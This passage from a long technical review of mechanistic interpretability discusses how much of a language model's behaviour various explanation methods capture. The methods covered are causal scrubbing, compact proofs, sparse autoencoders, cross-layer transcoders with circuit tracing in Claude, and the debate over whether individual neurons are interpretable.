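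The last case is an "explanation" that merely restates the matrix. It reproduces every output and intermediate step, and anyone with a computer can use it to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. It therefore passes the tests for prediction and replacement, including explanatory faithfulness, but it isn't brief. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe interpretability research in general as being in this odd position, where people know everything about a network at the level of its implementation and still don't understand it.

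### Description length

One way to take brevity into account is to measure an explanation by the number of bits needed to write it down. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, split the total into two parts:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover the model from it

A restated matrix needs no corrections, but it is as long as the original. Gauderis and colleagues mention the explanation that a component is "a mathematical function", which is true and very short, but the corrections would have to contain all the detail. A good explanation is short and needs only short corrections. For example, the map from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits in Nanda and colleagues' model has 57,856 entries, but nearly all of it can be written down with five frequencies and 5,120 coefficients, about 9% as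 many numbers. This saving is possible because the rest follows from sines and cosines, which the reader already knows, and it would not be possible for a million unrelated facts.

Gauderis and colleagues fix how faithful an explanation must be and then prefer the simplest one that qualifies, rather than simply minimizing the total. They also require an explanation to have enough detail to reconstruct each component it covers, which rules out explanations that get only the final output right.

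The weakness of this standard is that the length of a description depends on the reader's language. A description that uses sines is short for someone who knows trigonometry. Short descriptions also aren't always enlightening. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original but usually harder to understand. Measuring description length can therefore show when an explanation is no shorter than what it explains, but people still have to judge whether a shorter one makes sense to them.

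### From parts to outputs

Good explanations of most of a model's parts need not add up to good explanations of most of its outputs. Suppose that researchers understand 90% of the parts, that a particular output uses 205 of them, a plausible number for a small language model, and that each part is understood or not independently of the rest. The probability that they understand every part the output uses is

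0.9<sup>205</sup> ≈ 4 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

or about 4 in 10 billion. A typical output would involve 20 or so unexplained parts, and nearly all outputs would involve between about 10 and 30. For an even chance of understanding every part, the researchers would have to raise their coverage from 90% to 99.7%.

The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Most outputs may avoid the unexplained tenth if the model rarely uses those parts, but if every output uses them, no output has a complete explanation, however high the coverage. Requiring all 205 parts is also very strict, since some may barely affect the output. Coverage of 90% may still be useful, but we can infer little about outputs from it until someone tests the explanations together.

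Researchers may also have divided the model in the wrong places. Gauderis and colleagues argue that correct descriptions of each part can then fail to combine into an account of the whole.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published *Causal Scrubbing*, a method for testing all the claims in an explanation at once. The method starts from a precise hypothesis about which parts of a model matter for a behaviour and what information each part carries. It then replaces activations in every way that should make no difference to the behaviour if the hypothesis is true.

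Suppose a model takes three numbers, and the hypothesis is that part A detects whether the first is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D combines the two results, while part C and the third number are irrelevant. When the model runs on (5, 6, 7), the test can replace A's activation with the one from a run on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both. It can replace C's activation with one from a run on any input. The test chooses the substitutes at random, working back from the output to the input, and makes all the replacements in the same run. If performance drops, the hypothesis is incomplete or wrong.

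Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It hypothesized that two heads check whether the numbers of opening and closing brackets match and whether the string starts with an opening bracket, while a third head checks that no bracket closes before it opens. On a scale where 100% is the original loss and 0% is the loss with the correct answers shuffled, a detailed account of the first two heads recovered 88% and a detailed account of the third recovered 84%. Using both accounts together recovered 72%, a shortfall equal to the sum of the separate shortfalls of 12 and 16 points.

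The result for induction heads was more surprising, because they are the best-known example of a mechanism researchers understand. The team tested the simple account, in which the keys carry the previous token and the queries and values come straight from the embedding, on ordinary text where induction is likely to help. It recovered 35% of the performance in a two-layer model. To reach 86%, they had to let the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, let its queries and values also use the first layer's output at the current position, and add a special rule for three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. Researchers could explain how the heads continue a repeated random sequence without these details.

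A high score doesn't prove that an explanation is correct. If two properties always occur together in the test data, the method cannot show which one a part detects. An explanation can also score too high if it omits heads that counteract the mechanism, such as those that suppress the correct name in the indirect-object task. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add anything the explanation omits, to find which additions change the score most.

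Few researchers have adopted causal scrubbing. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop it, later said this was because it is somewhat annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, which he thinks they are. The results helped persuade his team to give up interpretability research within months, and he doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that was not a toy. Another researcher replied that the explanation of a modular-addition model had held up quite well under a test of this kind, which is compatible with Shlegeris's claim because that model is a toy.

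### Compact proofs

Causal scrubbing estimates an average over sampled inputs, whereas a proof can cover every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers wanted to know how little computation they could use to prove that a given model reaches a certain accuracy, and whether understanding the model would help.

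The head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number just below it, so the largest one gets most of the attention, and the head then copies what it attends to. A proof that uses this knowledge can skip most of the 16.8 million possible inputs. But the proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the most harmful values possible. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation.

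| Proof | Knowledge of the model that it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None; runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | The output is a sum of a direct path and one head's path | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | Also, attention grows with the size of the number | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

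The operations and dimensions are rounded to powers of two, and the accuracies are averages over the 151 models. Using the model's structure cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. A further 16-fold cut in computation lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. The guarantee tended to be tighter when the simplified account of attention was closer to the truth, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade explanations for both accuracy and simplicity.

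Gross and colleagues define unexplained dimensions as the number of free values still needed to describe the model's behaviour fully, assuming that the proof's structural claims hold. This is not a count of weights. Each of these models has only 8,320 weights, but the brute-force figure is 1.1 billion because it treats all 64 output scores on each of the 16.8 million inputs as separate facts. The measure does show that one can quantify how much of a model's behaviour is unexplained without first deciding which weights count as explained.

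Errors with no visible pattern are the main obstacle to these proofs. The largest component of the table of attention scores is about 620 times as large as the next, so that component alone approximates the table very well. Approximating the embedding, query and key matrices separately saves the work of multiplying them. But if one then assumes that their small errors combine in the worst way, the estimated error is orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee is useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation for why such errors don't accumulate. If so, proofs of this kind will get weaker with every layer added to the one-layer models studied here.

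### Estimates for frontier models

Nobody has applied standards this strict to a whole frontier model, and public estimates of how much people understand of such models use other measures. The best known comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He reports that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 3%.

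The numerator counts features that a training procedure extracted and an AI system described. The denominator is a guess. If the true total were 100 million, the share would be 30%, and if it were 10 billion, the share would be 0.3%. Either figure would be a share of features rather than weights, because it does not cover the weights that compute a feature or respond to it. Amodei treats finding circuits as a separate task. He says that researchers had found only a small number of circuits by hand, and he expects a model to contain millions.

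Anthropic is vaguer about how much of a model's computation it has explained. In its account of how it traces circuits in Claude, the company says that even on short, simple prompts the method captures only a fraction of the total computation, and that some of the mechanisms it finds may be artefacts of the tools. This judgement applies to individual prompts and cannot be converted into a percentage of the model.

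Outsiders could not calculate what share of a closed model's weights has been explained, even with a list of the explained ones, because they would not know the total. Anthropic, for example, has not disclosed how many parameters Claude 3 Sonnet has. The total is public for models whose weights anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-V3.

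## How much of a model its learned features reproduce

Anthropic extracted the 30 million features that Amodei counted in Claude 3 Sonnet by training a separate network on the model's activations. These features are distinct from the model's neurons. Researchers can also replace part of a model with such a network, run the result on ordinary text and measure how much worse the predictions become. They can then calculate coverage without guessing how many features a model contains. But the figure depends heavily on the scale, and in the best-known case, from 2024, it is either 98% or 10%.

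### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, which it learns during training. For an activation vector x it computes

z = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub>(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W<sub>dec</sub>z + b

The encoder, W<sub>enc</sub>, has a row for each feature and measures how closely x matches each row. The vectors b and c are learned constants, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The result, z, is the list of feature activations. The decoder, W<sub>dec</sub>, has a column for each feature, giving that feature's direction. Multiplying each column by its feature's activation and adding up the results gives x̂, the reconstruction of x. For the three arrows that fit into two dimensions, an ideal autoencoder would have three features, with the arrows as its decoder columns.

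Training lowers

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> z<sub>i</sub>

The first term is the squared length of the error. The second grows with the total activity of the features, so it favours solutions in which few are active, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, an autoencoder with more features than dimensions could simply copy x.

The penalty also makes activations too small. If x has length 1 and a single feature points in exactly the direction of x, the loss at activation z is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1, so the reconstruction is too short even though the feature is correct. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest activations. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a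 collection of such networks for Google's Gemma 3 models, used JumpReLU, which zeroes any activation below a learned threshold, and penalized the number of active features instead of the size of their activations.

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens, taken from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. Many features in large autoencoders go dead, meaning that they stop activating on any text. Up to 90% did in some of the team's tests, but countermeasures reduced this to 7% in the GPT-4 autoencoder. Gao and colleagues also report that an earlier autoencoder from Anthropic had 34 million features, of which only 12 million were alive. This is presumably the autoencoder behind Amodei's figure. If so, counting only live features cuts his numerator by almost two thirds and lowers the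 estimate from 3% to 1.2%, with the denominator unchanged.

When researchers insert an autoencoder at one point in a model, its reconstruction x̂ replaces the original activation x, and the difference x − x̂ is lost. The model still uses all its original weights before and after that point. Even a perfect reconstruction would therefore show only that the features contain what the later layers need, not how the model computes or uses them.

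### Three scores for one replacement

The simplest score compares the error with how much the activations vary:

variance explained = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation, and both sums run over many tokens. Always guessing the average scores 0%, and perfect reconstruction scores 100%.

Stefan Heimersheim, a researcher at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, points out that two widely used software packages instead take the ratio for each token separately and then average the ratios. Suppose one activation has a squared distance of 100 from the average and a squared error of 10, and another has a squared distance of 1 and a squared error of 0.8. Dividing the total error by the total squared distance gives a score of 1 − 10.8/101, or 89%. Averaging the two ratios, 0.1 and 0.8, gives 1 − 0.45, or 55%. Heimersheim found the two scores roughly proportional on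 real autoencoders, so the choice of method seldom changes which autoencoder scores higher, but it can make scores from different papers impossible to compare.

A high score does not show that the activations consist of features, either. Heimersheim sorted the activations of Pythia-70M, a small open model, into 4,096 or 16,384 clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster. This explained 72% to 87% of the variance, about as much as ordinary sparse autoencoders and less than the better ones, which often exceed 90%. Heimersheim does not count the result as evidence for or against autoencoders. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time. Such an autoencoder would be a lookup table and would not explain the activations, just as a table of sums reproduces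 modular addition without explaining it.

Variance also treats all errors of the same size alike, whether or not the later layers depend on them. Loss recovered, the second score, avoids this by measuring the effect on the model's predictions. For an autoencoder in the residual stream, the usual baseline is to set the whole stream to zero at that point. This erases everything the model has computed so far, so almost any replacement looks good by comparison.

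For this reason, Gao and colleagues proposed a third score. It is the pretraining compute (the arithmetic done in the main phase of training) that a model would need to reach the same loss as the model with the autoencoder inserted, as a share of what the original model used. Researchers can estimate this from smaller models in the same series or from the point in the original model's training at which it had that loss. The two methods can give different results because a large model partway through training is usually worse than a smaller one that has used the same compute.

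Consider an invented model with a loss of 2.00 nats, which rises to 12.00 when the stream is zero. Suppose that a model trained with a share s of the original compute reaches a loss of

loss(s) = 1.5 + 0.5 × s<sup>−0.15</sup>

where 1.5 nats is the part that no amount of compute removes. The two scores then compare as follows.

| Loss with the replacement | Loss recovered | Pretraining compute recovered |
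|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 95% | 1% |
| 2.20 | 98% | 11% |
| 2.10 | 99% | 30% |
| 2.01 | 99.9% | 88% |

A replacement that recovers 98% of the loss predicts no better than a model trained with a ninth of the original's compute. Almost all the useful differences between replacements lie between 98% and 100% of the loss recovered.

In 2024, a 16-million-feature autoencoder trained on GPT-4's activations recovered 98.2% of the loss, but inserting it raised GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with only 10% of the pretraining compute. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) still used this result as its example of how much inserting an autoencoder degrades a model.

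The 10% can also mislead, because it isn't the share of GPT-4's mechanisms that the features capture. A model trained with a tenth of the compute has most of the same basic abilities. The percentage also depends on how fast loss falls with compute in the series of models used for comparison, so the same loss in nats would give a different percentage in another series. Still, the compute score is the more informative of the two for a large model. Such a model differs from a much smaller one in having many abilities that each matter for few tokens. These abilities barely affect the average loss, so a replacement could lose most of them and still recover 98%.

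Gao and colleagues found that an autoencoder's reconstruction error falls along a smooth curve as its number of features grows, but the curve fits the data much better if it levels off above zero. They mention unstructured noise in the activations as one possible reason. Larger models in the GPT-4 series also needed more features to reach the same error.

Autoencoders can also be trained directly to preserve the model's predictions. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned some of the Gemma autoencoders on a combination of the reconstruction error and the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the autoencoder. This is meant to make the features capture what affects the output, even when it accounts for little of the variance in the activations.

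### Transcoders and replacement models

An autoencoder's input and target are the same vector, so it describes a state of the model and not a step of its computation. A transcoder describes a step. It reads the residual stream just before an MLP and learns to predict that MLP's output, y, from a small number of active features:

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + a penalty for active features

Each transcoder feature has its own incoming and outgoing weights, as a neuron does, but there are many more features than neurons and few are active at once. The transcoder comes closer to explaining weights because it replaces the MLP's two weight matrices. But it replaces them with new weights, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues split up the model's own matrices.

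Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder. Its features at layer k read the residual stream x<sup>k</sup> at that layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

a<sup>k</sup> = JumpReLU(W<sub>enc</sub><sup>k</sup> x<sup>k</sup>)

ŷ<sup>ℓ</sup> = Σ<sub>k≤ℓ</sub> W<sub>dec</sub><sup>k→ℓ</sup> a<sup>k</sup>

Training adds up the squared errors over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty:

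loss = Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> ‖ŷ<sup>ℓ</sup> − y<sup>ℓ</sup>‖² + λ Σ<sub>i</sub> tanh(c × ‖W<sub>dec,i</sub>‖ × a<sub>i</sub>)

The second sum runs over all features in all layers, and c is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty is close to a count of the active features. A feature that stays useful through many layers can appear once instead of once per layer.

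For the four-layer model with 67 million weights, a cross-layer transcoder with 10,000 features per layer would need 107.5 million weights, almost six times the 18.9 million MLP weights it replaces. The encoders would have 30.7 million of these. The other 76.8 million would be in ten decoder matrices, because the first layer's features write to four MLPs, the second layer's to three, and so on. Measured by description length, the transcoder is therefore worse than the MLPs, unless one counts only the few features active on a given input. The number of decoder matrices grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. *Gemma Scope 2* accordingly has single-layer transcoders for models of up to 27 billion parameters, but cross-layer ones only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder for a 9-billion-parameter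 model would take about 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip.

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with the transcoder produces a replacement model, in which the attention blocks run as before. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its reconstruction error, normalized for the size of the outputs, was 11.5%. The replacement model chose the same most likely next token as the original for 50% of prompts. To exclude easy cases, the team included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

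Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model from October 2024, was harder to reproduce. Even with 30 million features, an average of 235 of them active per token, the error was 21.7%. Errors also compound, because each layer of the replacement model takes the imperfect output of earlier layers as input.

### Building a graph for one prompt

Because the replacement model is so inexact, Ameisen and colleagues trace circuits in a corrected version that holds for a single prompt.

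1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention proportions, the scale factors in its rescaling steps and the output of every MLP.
2. They compute the active features at each token and add to every reconstruction exactly what it lacks, y − ŷ. They also freeze the attention proportions and scale factors at the recorded values. The result, the local replacement model, gives the same output as the original.
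3. They draw a graph with four kinds of nodes: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens.
4. They calculate the strength of each connection from a source s to a target t as a<sub>s</sub> × w<sub>s→t</sub>, where a<sub>s</sub> is the activation of the source. The weight w<sub>s→t</sub> adds up every direct route between the two, through the residual stream and through the value and output matrices of attention heads.
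5. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and about 20% of the behaviour explained.

Freezing makes step 4 possible. Once the attention proportions and scale factors are constants and the transcoder has replaced the MLPs, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming connections. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. But because the attention proportions are fixed, the graph doesn't explain why each head attends where it does.

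Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones. They show that something the transcoder missed affected a later feature, but not what it was or where it came from. The exact match in step 2 is no evidence for the explanation, because the error nodes supply whatever is missing and would produce the same match even if the transcoder were untrained.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

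The researchers looked at texts that activate each feature in the graph and grouped features with related meanings. One group responds to Dallas, another to Texas, and another to the word "capital". Other groups make the model more likely to name a capital or to say "Austin" in particular. In the graph, the Dallas group activates the Texas group, and the "capital" group activates the group that promotes capitals. The Texas group and the group that promotes capitals both activate the features that promote "Austin". Dallas features also connect directly to the "Austin" features, bypassing the Texas group.

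These connections belong to the local replacement model, so the team tested them in Claude itself. They suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas features became less active, the features that promote capitals barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the group that promotes capitals, the model's completions were not capitals.

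In the most convincing test, the team ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features that respond to California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorized link from Dallas to Austin could not produce that answer. Some other substitutions, with places that are not US states, required stronger activation to change the output.

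Part of the agreement in such tests is automatic, because the experiment holds the MLP outputs at fixed values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output. Switching a group off often isn't enough to change the answer, so the tests need negative multiples. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that switching it off isn't enough because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

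### Scoring the graph

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph the features account for. For both, they ignore the signs of each node's incoming connections and rescale their strengths to add up to one. Completeness is the share of these inputs that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, with more weight given to influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to an error.

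Suppose an output depends on a chain of three steps, and 20% of the input at each step comes from an error node. Completeness is then 0.80, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51. For a prompt that the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

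The second scores differ so much mainly because the chains differ in length. If every step lost the same share, these scores would correspond to about 2.2 steps for the cross-layer transcoder and 4.0 for the separate ones. On another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues measured average path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7. A shorter path is easier to read and accumulates fewer errors, so it improves the score whether or not the model computes its answer that way.

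A cross-layer transcoder may sometimes misrepresent the steps a model takes. On a prompt that asks for the country of Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, but the cross-layer transcoder did not. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a short research project posted on the forum LessWrong, gives a clearer example, using a toy model with a known circuit of several steps. The transcoder reproduced the model's behaviour but replaced the chain with a sum of single steps. The sparsity penalty encourages this because one early feature that writes to several layers incurs a smaller penalty than a chain of separate features. This bias cannot have created the two-step route in the Dallas example, but it could have exaggerated the shortcut.

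More general tests of the graphs gave mixed results. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The team also disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The two models diverged considerably over further layers, so the graphs are a better guide to a feature's nearby effects than to its distant ones.

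These scores don't measure whether people have understood the features. On two-digit addition, the researchers could check a feature on all 10,000 problems, and they discovered that they had mislabelled several. For example, they thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it detects a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. A larger transcoder can make understanding harder, because raising the reconstruction score can mean adding features with narrower explanations. When the team collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no feature was active on all of them, and features became more specialized as the transcoder grew.

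Lindsey and colleagues estimated in March 2025 that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is the researchers' judgement about prompts they chose, and it doesn't measure what share of the model's behaviour the graphs explain.

Many of the failures come from attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the head attended there because "Aunt" came before it. This is the induction mechanism, which Elhage and colleagues had identified from the weights of small models four years earlier. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph connects the answer "B" to the option marked B but not to any step that identifies 1945 as correct.

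Other failures come from reconstruction errors. When a user asked for malware in a request with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The model refused, but the graph could not show why. A transcoder trained on ordinary text is least accurate on unusual inputs, so a good average score is weak evidence that it is accurate on them.

### Results on newer models

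Researchers outside Anthropic have since built these tools for open models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe a public library that first supported a two-billion-parameter Gemma and a small Llama and now also supports Qwen3-4B. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents another library and uses it to train a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which took 17 hours on eight H100 chips. For that model and GPT-2, the paper reports explained variance of 0.7 to 0.8, replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95.

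These graph scores are higher than those of the 2025 example, even though the transcoders miss 20% to 30% of the variance. The models and prompts differ, and a model may need only a few steps to complete a short prompt such as 'The opposite of "large" is'. GPT-2's graph scored 0.77 for replacement on that prompt.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) studied models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. With transcoders in place, the smallest one chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. The increase from the 50% of 2025 is not clear evidence of rapid progress, because the study used prompts from its own memory tasks, whereas Ameisen and colleagues had removed every token that their model predicted with high confidence. These scores also can't be compared with the 10% for GPT-4, which is a share of pretraining compute.

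Anthropic still uses sparse autoencoders to look for worrying behaviour in its models, according to its *Circuits Updates* (2026). This is difficult in practice because even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of which concern only syntax or word choice. In an experiment on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, researchers in the company's fellowship programme therefore averaged the residual stream over each turn of the conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. An AI judge preferred the resulting features as a full description of a turn 77% of the time. They were less precise, however, with 74% accuracy when used to identify the right turn from ten, compared with 95% for ordinary features. Loss recovered and compute recovered do not apply to such an autoencoder, because the model needs a separate vector for every token and the autoencoder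 therefore cannot replace any part of it.

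## How many neurons can be described in words

Researchers turned to autoencoders and transcoders largely because a model's own neurons seemed uninterpretable. Two studies from 2023 measured how interpretable neurons were. In OpenAI's study, GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and then predicted from the description alone how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of a text. About 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the study's most generous measure. In Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

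In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata quotes both figures and argues that neurons are far easier to understand than they suggest. Cammarata started the OpenAI project, co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire. The argument matters for coverage because MLPs hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer's layers, and nearly all of an MLP's weights belong to its neurons. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the argument. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

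### What the 90% counts

Cammarata's best-known figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. Roughly 90% of its neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The neurons in most current models have two sets of incoming weights, g and u, and compute

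activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the residual stream and SiLU is a curve that flattens negative numbers to nearly zero. If g · x is 3 and u · x is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If u · x is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its outgoing weights from the stream instead of adding them. Positive and negative activations can have unrelated triggers and always have opposite effects, so Cammarata describes them separately.

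Counting poles rather than neurons makes the percentage higher. A neuron with one job at each pole has two jobs, but it counts as two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles had one job and the two poles of a neuron were independent, 81% of neurons would have one job at each pole. The unit, the model, the tools and the standard for success all changed between the 1.7% and 90% figures, so the rise doesn't measure progress on a single scale.

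Cammarata offers the percentages only as a rough guide, and added them because early readers wanted a number. They depend on which layers are included, how weak an activation still counts, and what counts as a single job. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The auditing tool also listed several unrelated jobs for it, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat", and the tool had looked only at the preceding words. In smaller samples that Cammarata examined more closely, counting only strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. But rechecking apparent failures can only raise the score, so a fair audit needs to recheck apparent successes in the same way.

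### Superposition or generalization

Cammarata also disputes superposition, the usual explanation of why one neuron responds to several things. Under superposition, a model with too few neurons could overlap unrelated features in many ways that work about equally well. Researchers would then learn almost nothing from the arrangement that training produced, and would have to undo it before they could study the model.

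Cammarata thinks that models mostly do something more orderly, which the essay calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one trigger and, as training continues, gains new ones that are each related to a trigger it already has. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call its triggers an arbitrary mixture.

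The case against superposition begins with the two examples from InceptionV1 that had helped to establish it. Olah and colleagues used generated images to rule out a visual similarity between the cats and cars that activate one neuron, and Cammarata now argues that the image generator was at fault. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, the network's training photographs include so many cats and dogs that generated images drift towards them. Images from a generator that stays closer to how real photographs activate the network showed that the neuron detects V shapes, including fox faces, flames and the jets of fireboats. Its negative pole responds to round things such as balls and wheels.

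In the other example, a car feature seemed to spread over neurons for dogs. Those neurons respond to objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as many dogs and cars do in photographs. If the network were storing the car there in superposition, some later neuron should recover it from that combination, but Cammarata found none that did. Cammarata also doesn't know of anyone who has published a second circuit of this kind.

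InceptionV1's last layer had looked even worse, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data but added later improvements in architecture, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In the smaller versions, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

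In the most direct test, according to Leiphone, Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained it from scratch. Superposition should have filled the ten neurons with unrelated features, but each stayed readable and covered a wider range of related features. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. The essay also has evidence against sparse autoencoders, the usual remedy for superposition. According to Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, they mostly found copies of neurons that already existed.

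Heimersheim accepts that some supposedly polysemantic neurons have a single meaning, but he does not find the ten-neuron test convincing because superposition needs many dimensions. The cosine similarity of two random directions in d dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, which is 0.32 for ten dimensions and 0.04 for 768. With only ten neurons, features that shared the space would interfere badly, so nobody should expect a network to use superposition there. The objection is weaker against the full-size image models.

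Heimersheim has a different argument for language models. The models seem to carry out more independent computations, such as looking up facts, than they have neurons, and he sees no way to do this if every neuron has only one meaning. In principle, a network can do it by using each neuron in many computations. For example, suppose a layer has to detect which pairs of m features are present together. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, but as long as few features are present at once, a known construction approximates all the answers with a number of neurons that grows only slightly faster than m<sup>2/3</sup>. The construction proves that such a network can exist, but not that training produces one.

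One weakness of recursive generalization is that a long enough chain can connect almost any two concepts. In one of Cammarata's examples, as Leiphone retells it, a neuron began with rapeseed flowers and spread to other yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers and finally broccoli. A plausible chain found afterwards is weak evidence. Cammarata has better evidence from watching neurons grow during training, but correctly predicting a neuron's next offshoot would be stronger still.

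The two accounts may be less different than the dispute suggests. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that most studies of superposition have assumed uncorrelated features. Real features often occur together, and a model that overlapped correlated ones would have neurons whose meanings are related, as recursive generalization also predicts. Alternatively, a neuron may detect a single concept that the observer lacks. A comment on the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical researcher who knows little thermodynamics and is baffled by a direction that tracks a system's entropy. The V-shape neuron seems to have been a simple case of this.

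The essay describes itself as a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Researchers can test descriptions of neurons directly, whichever account of superposition is right.

### Testing the descriptions

Goodfire published such tests in November 2026 in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). All five authors, including Cammarata, work at the company. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights for each token.

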